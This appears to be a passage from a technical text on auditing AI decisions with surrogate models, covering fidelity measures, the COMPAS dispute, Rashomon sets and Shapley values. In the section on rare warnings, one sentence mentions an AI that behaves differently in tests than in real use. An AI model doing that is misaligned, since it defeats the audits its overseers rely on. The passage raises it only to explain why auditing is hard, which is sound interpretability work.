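A surrogate is calibrated if the AI picks A about 70% of the time in cases where the surrogate gives A a probability of 70%, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration reveals overconfidence but shows little about whether the surrogate can distinguish cases where the AI picks A from cases where it doesn't. Freedman and Toni's design presents every pair of options in both orders, so an AI with no preference for the first position picks A half the time overall. A surrogate that always gave A a probability of 50% would then be perfectly calibrated without explaining any of the AI's choices.

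Burger also warns against mistaking a surrogate's agreement with the AI for calibration to the world. If an AI and its surrogate both put a patient's risk at 20% and the true risk is 5%, the surrogate is faithful to the AI, but both forecasts are too high.

When the AI reports probabilities, researchers can compare its log-odds directly with the surrogate's, usually with R², the share of the variation in the AI's log-odds that the surrogate accounts for. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces do not give users the probabilities. Estimating probabilities from a few repeated runs works badly. For example, if an AI picks A on all three runs, its observed log-odds are infinite.

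R² also depends on how varied the cases are. If a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale and the AI's log-odds have a standard deviation of 3 across the test cases, R² is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. On a set of closer choices, where the AI's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, the same errors give an R² of 0.56. Adding very easy cases can therefore raise R² without improving the surrogate. When researchers compute R² as a squared correlation, as Chlenski and colleagues do, R² also ignores errors of scale, so a surrogate whose log-odds are all half the right size can have an R² of 1. The average absolute difference between the surrogate's log-odds and the AI's has neither problem, and *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports it alongside R².

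A surrogate with a high R² can still miss what distinguishes a model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers, and found that some matched a network closely but did not reproduce its gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a hospital chose a network because it handled a few difficult cases well, a surrogate could match the network almost everywhere and still fail on those cases.

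### Subgroups and neighbourhoods

All these scores are averages, so a score can be good because of cases that nobody needs explained. Chlenski and colleagues, for example, applied the same measures to surrogates that were other language models, not fitted regressions. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared the models' log-odds in pairs. The median R² was 0.718 over all questions, but only 0.498 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.407 among those whose answer was "false".

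The pooled figure is higher because most models distinguish the two kinds of question. Their log-odds form two clusters, one for each answer, and R² counts the distance between the clusters as variation the surrogate explains. A high R² may therefore mainly show that both models usually answer correctly.

They also compared what drove the answers by deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time and recording how far each model's log-odds moved. The median R² between two models' responses to these deletions was 0.451, and it fell to 0.168 for single-word deletions. Randomness in the models does not explain the sentence-level result, because repeated runs put the ceiling at 0.913 or higher. For sentence deletions, pooling all the questions exaggerates the gap between how well models agree on answers and how well they agree on what drives them. Among questions with the same correct answer, the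 R² for sentence deletions was about 0.43, close to the figures for the answers themselves. On questions that both models got right, the models agreed more about the deletions than about the log-odds. Even so, measuring agreement on answers does not replace checking whether the models agree on what drives them.

Researchers can report fidelity separately for each group of cases, because the average can be misleading. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a version of fidelity for unbalanced data that scores each class of outcome separately. If an AI rejects 95% of loan applications, a surrogate that rejects every application agrees with the AI on 95% of them overall, but on none of the applications the AI approves.

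Local surrogates raise the same issue. Burger trained a small neural network to sort points on a plane into two classes and picked 50 points where it was almost undecided. He drew thousands of random points around each one, fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs, and tested the regression on fresh points drawn the same way.

| Distance from the point explained | Share of test points | Average squared error |
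|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The overall error is the average of the three regional errors, weighted by how many points fall in each region. The surrogate does worst in the inner region, closest to the point being explained, but few points fall there, so that region barely affects the overall error. The surrogate's skill, measured against a baseline that always gives the network's average output, was 0.74 overall and 0.26 in the inner region. At the 50 points being explained, its probability differed from the network's by an average of 19 percentage points. Burger chose points on the boundary between the classes, where a straight-line approximation has the most room for error, so the gap between the two skill scores would probably be smaller elsewhere. But people are also most likely to want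 explanations for borderline decisions.

A reported fidelity percentage may not be a rate of agreement. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses cheap language models to produce local explanations of expensive ones and reports "over 90% fidelity". A cheap model passes the paper's test if its explanations achieve at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations built from the expensive model. If the expensive model's explanations matched it on 80% of nearby inputs, the cheap model's explanations would need to match it on only 72%. The test also excludes inputs on which the two models disagree. This is a sensible precaution before using the cheap model's explanation, but the score then describes only the remaining inputs.

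### A rare warning

A surrogate can have very high fidelity and still miss an attribute that overrides everything else in the AI's decisions. Suppose an AI approves effective plans that carry no safety warning and rejects all others. Half of all plans are effective, and 4% carry a warning, independently of whether they are effective. A surrogate that approves all effective plans and rejects the rest is wrong only about effective plans that carry a warning, which make up 0.5 × 0.04 = 2% of all plans. It therefore agrees with the AI 98% of the time.

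This surrogate gives warnings no weight, yet a warning lowers the AI's approval rate from 50% to zero. If half of all plans carried a warning, the surrogate's agreement with the AI would fall to 75%, even though neither of them had changed.

A random test set of 100 plans from the original mix has a 13% chance of containing no effective plan with a warning, in which case the surrogate gets a perfect score. A regression that included the warning as an attribute would probably detect the warning's effect given enough data, since 1,000 plans would contain about 20 effective ones with a warning. But researchers who never recorded warnings would have no reason to suspect a problem, and those who prefer the simplest surrogate with at least 95% agreement would drop the warning even if they had recorded it. The problem is harder when an AI behaves differently in tests and in real use, because the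 test then contains none of the cases that matter.

The surrogate matches the AI on only half of the plans with a warning, so reporting agreement separately for those plans would expose the error. A test set in which half the plans carry a warning would also expose it, but the overall score would no longer reflect agreement on the mix of plans the AI normally receives.

### What a given level of fidelity guarantees

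High agreement does guarantee something about an attribute's average effect, and we can work out how much. Take a yes-or-no attribute that is present in a share p of the cases, and suppose the AI and the surrogate make different decisions in a share e of them. Let e₁ be the rate of disagreement among cases with the attribute and e₀ the rate among cases without it. Then

e = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₀

The attribute's average effect is the difference between these two groups' approval rates. The surrogate's approval rate can be wrong by at most e₁ in the first group and at most e₀ in the second, so its average effect can be wrong by at most e₁ + e₀. For a given e, this sum is largest when all the disagreements fall in the smaller group. Therefore

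error in average effect ≤ e / min(p, 1 − p)

In a balanced design, where half the cases have the attribute, the error is at most 2e.

The same reasoning works for an interaction between two yes-or-no attributes, which is the effect of one attribute when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. Each of the four combinations of attributes has its own approval rate, which can be wrong by as much as the rate of disagreement for that combination. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall in the rarest combination, so the error in the interaction is at most e divided by that combination's share of the cases, or 4e if all four are equally common.

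The actual errors of the surrogate that ignores warnings, shown in the table in percentage points, all equal these limits.

| | Warning on 4% of plans | Warning on 50% of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 98% | 75% |
| Error in the effect of effectiveness | 4 | 50 |
| Error in the effect of a warning | 50 | 50 |
| Error in their interaction | 100 | 100 |

At 98% agreement with the AI, the surrogate must be nearly right about effectiveness, which varies a lot, but it can be completely wrong about the warning. It can be even more wrong about how the two interact. Effectiveness raises the AI's approval rate by 100 percentage points when there is no warning and has no effect when there is a warning, while the surrogate gives it the same effect in both cases.

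Claims about interactions require much higher agreement between the surrogate and the AI than claims about single attributes. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points in a balanced design, researchers need 97.5% agreement for one attribute and 98.75% for a pairwise interaction. If each attribute is present in only 10% of cases, independently of the other, both are present in 1%, and the requirements rise to 99.5% and 99.95%. Real interactions are also often smaller than main effects, so a 5-point error distorts them proportionally more.

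Few studies of language models come close to such figures. In a balanced design, 80.4% agreement would guarantee an average effect only to within 39 percentage points. But much of the disagreement in Freedman and Toni's study is random variation in the AI's answers, which tends to cancel out in an average. Researchers who can estimate the AI's probabilities can replace e with the average gap between the AI's probability and the surrogate's. The same bounds then hold, and random variation no longer widens them.

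These are also worst cases, and an ordinary logistic regression can do better. If researchers fit one with an intercept and a yes-or-no attribute, and without a penalty on large weights, its average predicted probability exactly equals the AI's actual rate of choice, both among the training cases with that attribute and among those without it. The regression therefore reproduces the attribute's average effect in the training data, even if it predicts individual choices poorly. This isn't guaranteed for an interaction the regression leaves out or an attribute nobody recorded.

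### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute between ProPublica and Rudin over the COMPAS risk scores was about how much a surrogate's fit can prove. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* described a logistic regression that predicted whether each of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, received a medium or high score instead of a low one. The regression gave being Black a weight of 0.477 after controlling for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. ProPublica said that the test had "isolated the effect of race" and that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

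The 45% figure matches the regression's prediction for one kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, facing a felony charge and not rearrested within two years, the regression gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical Black man, it gives 26%, which is 45% higher. With four prior offences, the chances are 39% for the white man and 51% for the Black man, which is 30% higher.

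In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reproduced the large weight on race but rejected the conclusion. Their first objection is that ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands, so its regression treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. In their plot of scores against age, the lowest score at each age fell steeply among young defendants and more gently among older ones. If Black defendants in a band tend to be younger than the others, the regression may attribute the effect of their youth to race, because it ignores age differences within the band.

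Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict what remained of each score, with and without race. For the general score, the typical error of their boosted trees was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. Other methods gave similarly small differences. Because a surrogate without race does almost as well, an accurate surrogate that uses race is poor evidence that COMPAS uses it. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

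This second step is less secure than the first, because an effect can be meaningful even if it changes the overall error only slightly. About half the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black. If the whole improvement came from adding a fixed amount to their scores, that amount would be roughly 0.25 points. In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction, being four or five years younger adds about as much for defendants under 33. Even so, this would not show that COMPAS uses race. Its questionnaire covers education, work and drug use, and the researchers had none of those answers for the general score, so race could improve the predictions merely by standing in for them.

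Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, objected that Rudin and colleagues had read an informal description in its guide for practitioners as a full technical specification, and that the guide did not discuss how the model transforms its variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues replied that the description was an equation, and took the company's answer as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly. Northpointe also objected that their comparisons with and without age always included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. They replied that they could find no dependence on age at first arrest.

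ProPublica's best-known finding is that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of those who were Black and 23% of those who were white. This finding comes from comparing the scores with later arrests and does not depend on the regression.

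## Why equally good surrogates can give different explanations

Rudin and colleagues predicted COMPAS scores almost as well without race as with it. An analyst could report an effect of race on the scores only by keeping the surrogate that included race. Statisticians call this disagreement between similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

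### The Rashomon set

A Rashomon set contains every surrogate in a chosen class that fits almost as well as the best one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it using a reference model and a tolerance, ε. A surrogate g is in the set if

loss(g) ≤ loss(reference) + ε

The loss can be any measure of error, such as the share of choices on which the surrogate and the AI disagree. The reference is often the best surrogate the researchers have found.

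To measure how much a surrogate relies on an attribute, Fisher and colleagues scramble the attribute. They give each case the attribute's value from another case, picked at random, and see how much worse the predictions become:

model reliance = (loss with the attribute scrambled) / (loss without scrambling)

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling a feature's values doesn't change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance across the Rashomon set.

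The toy AI approves any plan that meets at least two of three conditions: being safe, cheap or effective. In a sample where safe plans are usually cheap, 45% of plans are both safe and cheap, 45% are neither, 5% are only safe and 5% are only cheap. Half the plans in each group are effective. The surrogate "approve if safe" then agrees with the AI on 95% of plans. Scrambling safety makes this surrogate no better than chance, so its disagreement with the AI rises from 5% to 50% and its reliance on safety is 10. "Approve if cheap" also agrees with the AI on 95% of plans, but its reliance on safety is 1 because it ignores safety.

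The ratio is undefined for a surrogate that never errs, because its original loss is zero. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, subtract the two losses instead. In percentage points, this gives:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the AI | Safety | Cheapness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 100% | 25 | 25 | 5 |
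| Approve if safe | 95% | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve if cheap | 95% | 0 | 45 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the importance of safety ranges from 0 to 45 across all the yes-or-no rules that use these three attributes. If the tolerance is below 2.5 points, only the two-of-three rule qualifies, because every other rule is wrong about at least one of the eight kinds of plan, and even the rarest kinds each make up 2.5% of the sample. The importance of safety is then exactly 25.

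Researchers can rarely use such a small tolerance. A real AI's choices are partly random, and the class may not contain the AI's exact rule, so a slightly lower loss is weak evidence that one surrogate is closer to the AI than another. There is no standard tolerance. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* gives 5% of the lowest loss as an example, while *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses 15%.

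Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS by fitting a flexible class of models to its scores. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in those scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS does. That is a much weaker assumption than that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, but nobody can check it without access to COMPAS.

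### Where the disagreement comes from

The explanations in the table differ because two of the surrogates fit imperfectly. "Approve if safe" and "approve if cheap" are wrong about different plans in the sample. Researchers can reduce this kind of disagreement by collecting more data, allowing more complicated surrogates and then tightening the tolerance.

More data of the same kind does not help if the surrogates differ only on cases that never occur. Suppose that in every pair the hospital collects, the safer plan is also more affordable, by the same number of levels. With weights of 1.2 for safety and 0.3 for affordability, an advantage of one level on both adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Weights of 0.3 and 1.2 also add 1.5, and so do weights of 10 and −8.5. All three surrogates fit equally well, however many pairs the hospital collects. Statisticians call such attributes collinear, and often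 use the word for strong correlations as well as perfect ones.

A measure of feature importance can depend heavily on cases missing from the data. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model that subtracts one feature from another when the two are always equal in the data. The model predicts zero for every case there, just like a model that ignores both features. But scrambling one feature creates cases in which the two differ, and the expected squared error rises from 1 to 3. The scrambled feature therefore looks important, even though it is unrelated to the outcome and never affected the original predictions.

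### One rule written three ways

Surrogates can also look different when they agree on every possible case. Let a, b and c stand for effective, safe and cheap, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each of the following reproduces the two-of-three rule exactly:

- **Additive score:** approve if a + b + c ≥ 2.
- **Decision tree:** ask first whether the plan is effective. If it is, approve it if it is safe or cheap. If it isn't, approve it only if it is both.
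- **Polynomial:** compute ab + ac + bc − 2abc, which is 1 for the plans the AI approves and 0 for the plans it rejects.

The additive score gives the three attributes equal weights, but unequal weights can produce the same decisions. "Approve if 2a + 3b + 4c ≥ 5" is one example, because any two of its weights add up to at least 5 and no single weight reaches 5. In a bar chart of these weights, cheapness (c) would look twice as important as effectiveness (a).

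The tree can support opposite conclusions about how important cheapness is. If it tests safety second, and cheapness only when the first two attributes don't settle the decision, then it tests effectiveness and safety for every plan but cheapness for only half of them. This makes cheapness look least important. But a common measure of importance for trees scores each attribute by how much testing it reduces the variance of the decisions. If all eight kinds of plan are equally common, the variance is 0.25 at the start, 0.1875 after testing effectiveness, 0.125 after testing safety, and zero at the end. Cheapness therefore accounts for half the reduction and the other two attributes for a quarter each, though safety would account for half if it were tested last.

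In the polynomial, no attribute has a term of its own, so it looks as if attributes matter only in combination. This too depends on the notation. If we code yes as 1 and no as −1, and call the recoded attributes x, y and z, the same rule becomes

approval = 1/2 + (x + y + z)/4 − xyz/4

Now each attribute has its own term, and the terms for pairs have disappeared.

These differences don't reflect any difference in the AI's decision policy. A measure that uses only the surrogate's decisions gives the same result for every version. If all eight kinds of plan are equally common, the main effect of safety is 50 percentage points, and scrambling safety always raises disagreement by 25 points. Researchers comparing surrogates of different forms should therefore use measures like these instead of judging importance from the weights or branches.

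All the versions match the AI on these eight kinds of plan, so no query about them can show which version is right. But the versions can differ on a new kind of plan, such as one with medium safety. If we code medium as b = 0.5, a plan that is cheap, ineffective and moderately safe scores 1.5 with equal weights, below the threshold of 2. With weights of 2, 3 and 4, it scores 5.5, above the threshold of 5. The two versions then predict different answers from the AI, and a query about this plan can test those predictions.

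### How much explanations vary in practice

Most experiments on the Rashomon effect fit models to data about the world rather than to an AI's choices. The problem is similar, because in both cases a model has to recover an unknown rule from examples of its results. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, simulated 81 datasets so that they would know the true rules. Each dataset had 5,000 cases, and the datasets differed in how many attributes they had, how strongly these were correlated, and how many nonlinear terms and interactions the rule contained. For each dataset, they took the ten most accurate models they could find, all within 3% of one another in accuracy, and ranked the attributes by the average size of their Shapley values.

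In one dataset, the same attribute ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. On average, an attribute's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of attributes, or two places in a list of 20, though some attributes moved much further. Correlation between attributes was the main property of the data that made the explanations unreliable.

Ten models are also a tiny sample of a Rashomon set. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that ten yes-or-no attributes allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four. Most of those trees would fit badly, but a handful of good models can still easily miss the most extreme explanations in the set, so the full range is at least as wide as the one they show.

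Wang and colleagues found that how often the ten models made the same predictions was almost uncorrelated with whether their Shapley rankings matched the true ranking (0.09). How closely the ten rankings matched one another was a much better indicator (0.79). A hospital that fits several surrogates should therefore compare their explanations as well as their fidelity.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on news articles, changing only the random numbers used to start training. Networks trained on the same data gave nearly identical outputs, but their attributions differed greatly in most cases.

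Even simple models that perform about equally well can give different explanations. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares near-optimal decision trees on a recidivism task and finds that the importance of two features based on prior offences ranges from zero to the highest of any feature. The two features overlap, so presumably a tree can often use one in place of the other.

Spieker and colleagues found much less variation. They trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, then kept the 16 house models and 27 wine models whose squared error was within 15% of the best. With SHAP, two models had different top attributes for the same case in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. With LIME, the figures were 3% for houses and less than 1% for wine.

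When the top attributes differed, Spieker and colleagues changed each one slightly to test whether each model was more sensitive to its own top attribute than the other model was. In about 70% of these comparisons, the expected pattern did not appear. So some of the disagreement seems to come from the explanation method, not the models. The method can also make agreement misleading. Spieker and colleagues warn that LIME may smooth over real differences between models and so give them the same top attribute.

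Freedman and Toni provide more direct evidence about surrogates for an AI. They compared the simple regression with two more flexible surrogates, one with separate weights for one-level and two-level advantages and one that estimates each combination of differences separately. All three agreed with the AI on 80.4% to 80.6% of choices. Their average losses on held-out choices were within 1% of one another, so they belong to the same Rashomon set even with a tolerance of 1%.

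| Surrogates compared | Same revealed driver |
|---|---|
| Simple regression and separate weights | 95.8% |
| Separate weights and separate combinations | 94.5% |
| Simple regression and separate combinations | 92.5% |

The lowest figure for any subject was 88.9%, for the simple regression and the separate combinations on drug choices.

Slightly changing a surrogate's form can change the driver without changing the prediction. Suppose plan A is one level safer and two levels more effective than plan B, and equally affordable. In the hospital's regression, safety contributes 1.2 and effectiveness contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so effectiveness is the driver. A surrogate with separate weights might assign 0.8 to one level of effectiveness and 1.1 to two levels. It would still predict A, but safety would be the driver.

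Freedman and Toni's figures are good evidence that their conclusions do not depend on which of the three surrogates they use. But a wider set of surrogates would probably disagree more than these figures suggest. All three surrogates use the same four attributes and depend only on the differences between the options. Freedman and Toni also drew the attribute levels at random, which avoids the strong correlations that cause the most trouble in other studies.

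### Interactions vary even more

Estimates of interactions between correlated attributes depend on the rare cases where the attributes differ. In the sample where safety and cheapness match in 90% of plans, the following three surrogates each agree with the AI on 95% of plans. The effects are in percentage points.

| Surrogate | Effect of safety on cheap plans | Effect of safety on expensive plans | Interaction |
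|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if safe and cheap | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Approve if safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Approve if safe or cheap | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Safety and cheapness seem useless without each other under the first surrogate, but complete substitutes under the last. In the AI's actual rule, safety raises the approval rate by 50 points among both cheap and expensive plans, so the average interaction is zero. The two surrogates' errors of 100 points are the largest possible at this level of agreement.

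In experiments on predicting recidivism and classifying images, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that fitted models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how important particular feature interactions were. They argue in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* that the interactions in any single model may not be trustworthy, even if the model predicts well.

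### A limit on rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of collinear attributes can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if an attribute has a larger attribution than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of attributes in order, with no ties.

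The proof is short and was also checked by computer. Suppose safety has the larger attribution in one good surrogate and cost has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking must put either safety or cost first. If it puts safety first and is stable, safety also comes first for the second surrogate. The ranking is then unfaithful to that surrogate, where cost has the larger attribution. Putting cost first would make the ranking unfaithful to the first surrogate.

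The main step in the argument is to show that equally good surrogates can rank two attributes in opposite orders. If the two attributes play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them in any surrogate produces another with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. A fitting procedure that treats the attributes alike is then equally likely to produce either ranking. Correlated attributes with clearly different effects need not behave this way, and the theorem does not apply to them if every good surrogate ranks them in the same order.

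Caraker and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds on 77 public datasets and found instability in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound because their survey had limited power to detect moderate instability. Most of the datasets come from people who didn't control the attributes when collecting the data, so the figure is a better guide to observational studies than to experiments like Freedman and Toni's.

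When two attributes are correlated, the fitting method affects how unevenly an explanation divides importance between them. With boosted trees, whichever attribute the first tree uses gets credit for most of the signal the two share. In an idealised model with a correlation of ρ, the first attribute's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, or about 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. In simulations, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single question and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, tends to keep one attribute and drop the other entirely. A random forest, which averages trees trained separately, shares the importance almost equally. An auditor who switched between these methods could therefore get three very different charts for the same AI.

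An ordinary logistic regression doesn't depend on a random seed, so it gives the same weights and the same ranking each time it is fitted to the same data, unless the attributes are perfectly collinear. But the Rashomon set still contains other surrogates that fit about equally well, and someone with an interest in the outcome could search it for the one that makes the AI look best.

### Averaging over surrogates

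To make explanations more stable, Caraker and colleagues train many models and average their attributions. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two collinear attributes differed between runs 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages of 25. Pairs with similar attributions need more models. In a breast cancer dataset, one pair still changed order 29.8% of the time with averages of 25 models and stopped only with averages of 50.

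Averaging makes the explanation less complete, because interchangeable attributes end up tied and the average no longer shows which of them a particular model uses. Caraker and colleagues argue that this information was unreliable anyway, since retraining would change it. This is a good argument if the aim is to describe what the data support, but it is less satisfying if the aim is to explain one existing AI, which may well use one attribute and ignore the other.

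Suppose an AI approves all cheap plans and ignores safety, but every safe plan in the sample is cheap and every unsafe plan is expensive. Half of the fitted surrogates might use safety and the other half cheapness. Averaging them would then give the two attributes equal importance, and adding more surrogates would make this result more stable but no more accurate. Wang and colleagues also tested averaging over the ten best models for each dataset. This made SHAP somewhat better at recovering the direction of attributes' effects, but the explanations for some datasets were still badly misleading.

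*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) proposes reporting only the comparisons on which all the good models agree. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of attributes are unranked. In the sample where safety and cheapness match in 90% of plans, every rule within 5 points of the best makes both at least as important as effectiveness. The rules disagree about whether safety or cheapness is more important, so a partial order would rightly leave that pair unranked.

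A good surrogate would rank effectiveness last, although the AI's rule treats safety, low cost and effectiveness alike. Effectiveness decides the outcome only when a plan is safe but expensive or cheap but unsafe, and the sample contains few such plans. All the good surrogates can therefore agree on a ranking that holds for the sample but not for a more varied set of plans.

### Asking the AI

An auditor who controls the AI's inputs can do better by collecting choices that distinguish the surrogates. Drawing the attributes independently removes the collinearity. If the toy AI receives all eight kinds of plan equally often, "approve if safe" agrees with it on only 75% of plans, down from 95%. Every rule other than two-of-three is wrong about at least one kind of plan, which is 12.5% of the total. With the same tolerance of 5 points, the Rashomon set now contains only two-of-three, and the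 importance of safety, which had ranged from 0 to 45 points, is exactly 25.

If testing a full set of new cases is impractical, the auditor can look for cases where the rival surrogates make different predictions and test the AI only on those. For example, the hospital whose safer plans were always more affordable cannot tell whether the weights should be 1.2 for safety and 0.3 for affordability or the reverse. It can give the AI a new pair of equally effective plans in which plan A is one level safer and plan B is one level more affordable.

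| Weights (safety, affordability) | Log-odds of choosing A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.3 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3, 1.2 | −0.9 | 29% |

The hospital gives the AI this pair of plans 20 times, varying the wording and order, and the AI chooses A 14 times. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the first surrogate over the last by 0.71/0.29, or about 2.45, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. The AI chooses A eight more times than B, so if the answers are independent, they favour the first surrogate by about 1,300 to 1.

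The same 20 answers favour the surrogate that gives safety four times the weight of affordability over the one with equal weights by only about 5 to 1. They are enough to reject the surrogate that gives affordability four times the weight of safety, but not to settle whether safety matters more, or by how much. The hospital can also use the answers to estimate the weights. It knows from the original data that the two weights add up to 1.5, and it can estimate the difference between them from the log-odds of 14 choices to 6, which are about 0.85. The weights are therefore about 1.17 for safety and 0.33 for affordability, with a wide margin of error.

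A query that separates two surrogates may still leave the auditor with a wrong one. Suppose the auditor of the toy AI is deciding between "approve if safe" and "approve if cheap", and asks about a plan that is effective, safe and expensive. The AI approves it, which rules out "approve if cheap". An auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that safety alone decides approval. If asked about a plan that is safe and expensive but not effective, the AI rejects it, which rules out "approve if safe" as well.

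## How Shapley values share out a decision among attributes

After choosing a surrogate, the hospital still has to turn it into an explanation. For surrogates that are too complicated to read directly, such as boosted trees, researchers usually use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the attributes, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a particular case and its output when none of the attributes are known.

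### The formula and its axioms

Suppose the attributes of a plan become known one at a time. Each one changes the model's output by some amount, which can depend on what was already known. An attribute's Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of attributes that excludes attribute i, and n is the number of attributes. The coalition function v(S) gives the model's output when only the attributes in S are known. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before i.

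The toy AI approves a plan if it meets at least two of three conditions. For a plan that meets all three, we calculate safety's Shapley value as follows, treating every unknown condition as unmet.

| Already known | Share of orders | Output before | Output after adding safety | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheap | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
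| Effective and cheap | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Safety's Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the other two conditions have the same value.

Two AIs can have the same Shapley values for a plan but respond differently when the plan changes. Suppose an additive AI's probability of approval rises by 1/3 for each condition the plan meets. Its Shapley values for this plan are 1/3 each, the same as the toy AI's. If the plan stops being safe, the toy AI still approves it, but the additive AI's probability of approval falls to 2/3.

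This follows from the conditions, or axioms, that Shapley values satisfy:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known.
- **Symmetry:** two attributes that always make the same difference have the same value.
- **Null player:** an attribute that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a coalition function is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

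*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that Shapley values are the only attribution method that satisfies all four axioms. For the plan that meets every condition, efficiency and symmetry are enough to give each attribute a share of one third, because both AIs have a total of 1 to divide among three interchangeable attributes. The axioms describe a fair division, which may not show how the attributes combine.

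Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give the similar example of a model that computes x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, each input has a Shapley value of 1. But setting x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 1. They propose giving each group of interacting inputs a single joint value. For the toy AI, this would put all three conditions in one group with a value of 1, which is accurate but explains very little.

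### What it means for an attribute to be unknown

A model usually needs a value for every input, so researchers have to decide what to put in place of the unknown ones. There are three common choices of coalition function:

- A **fixed baseline** replaces unknown attributes with reference values, such as "condition not met".
- **Independent replacement** draws the unknown attributes from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the model's outputs.
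- **Conditional replacement** averages only over cases that share the known attributes' values.

The choice can change the explanation completely. The toy AI approves a plan that is effective and cheap but unsafe. The following values all explain that decision.

| What replaces unknown attributes | Effective | Cheap | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions met | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All conditions met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
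| Random draws, all eight kinds of plan equally common | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

The second row is all zeros because the AI would approve the baseline plan too, so there is no difference to share out. In the third row, the plan's lack of safety counts against approval because the AI approves only a quarter of unsafe plans. Independent and conditional replacement give the same values here because the three conditions are unrelated in this population.

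When attributes are related, conditional replacement can credit an attribute that the model never uses. Suppose an AI gives a plan one point for being safe and one for being cheap. The cheap plans are exactly the ones that use generic drugs, but the AI ignores whether drugs are generic. Half of all plans are safe and half are cheap, independently of each other, so the average score is 1. For a plan with all three attributes, which scores 2, the conditional Shapley values are 1/2 for safety, 1/4 for cheapness and 1/4 for generic drugs. Learning that the plan uses generic drugs reveals that it is cheap, and vice versa, so whichever of the two comes first in an order gets the full 1/2, and each comes first in half of the orders.

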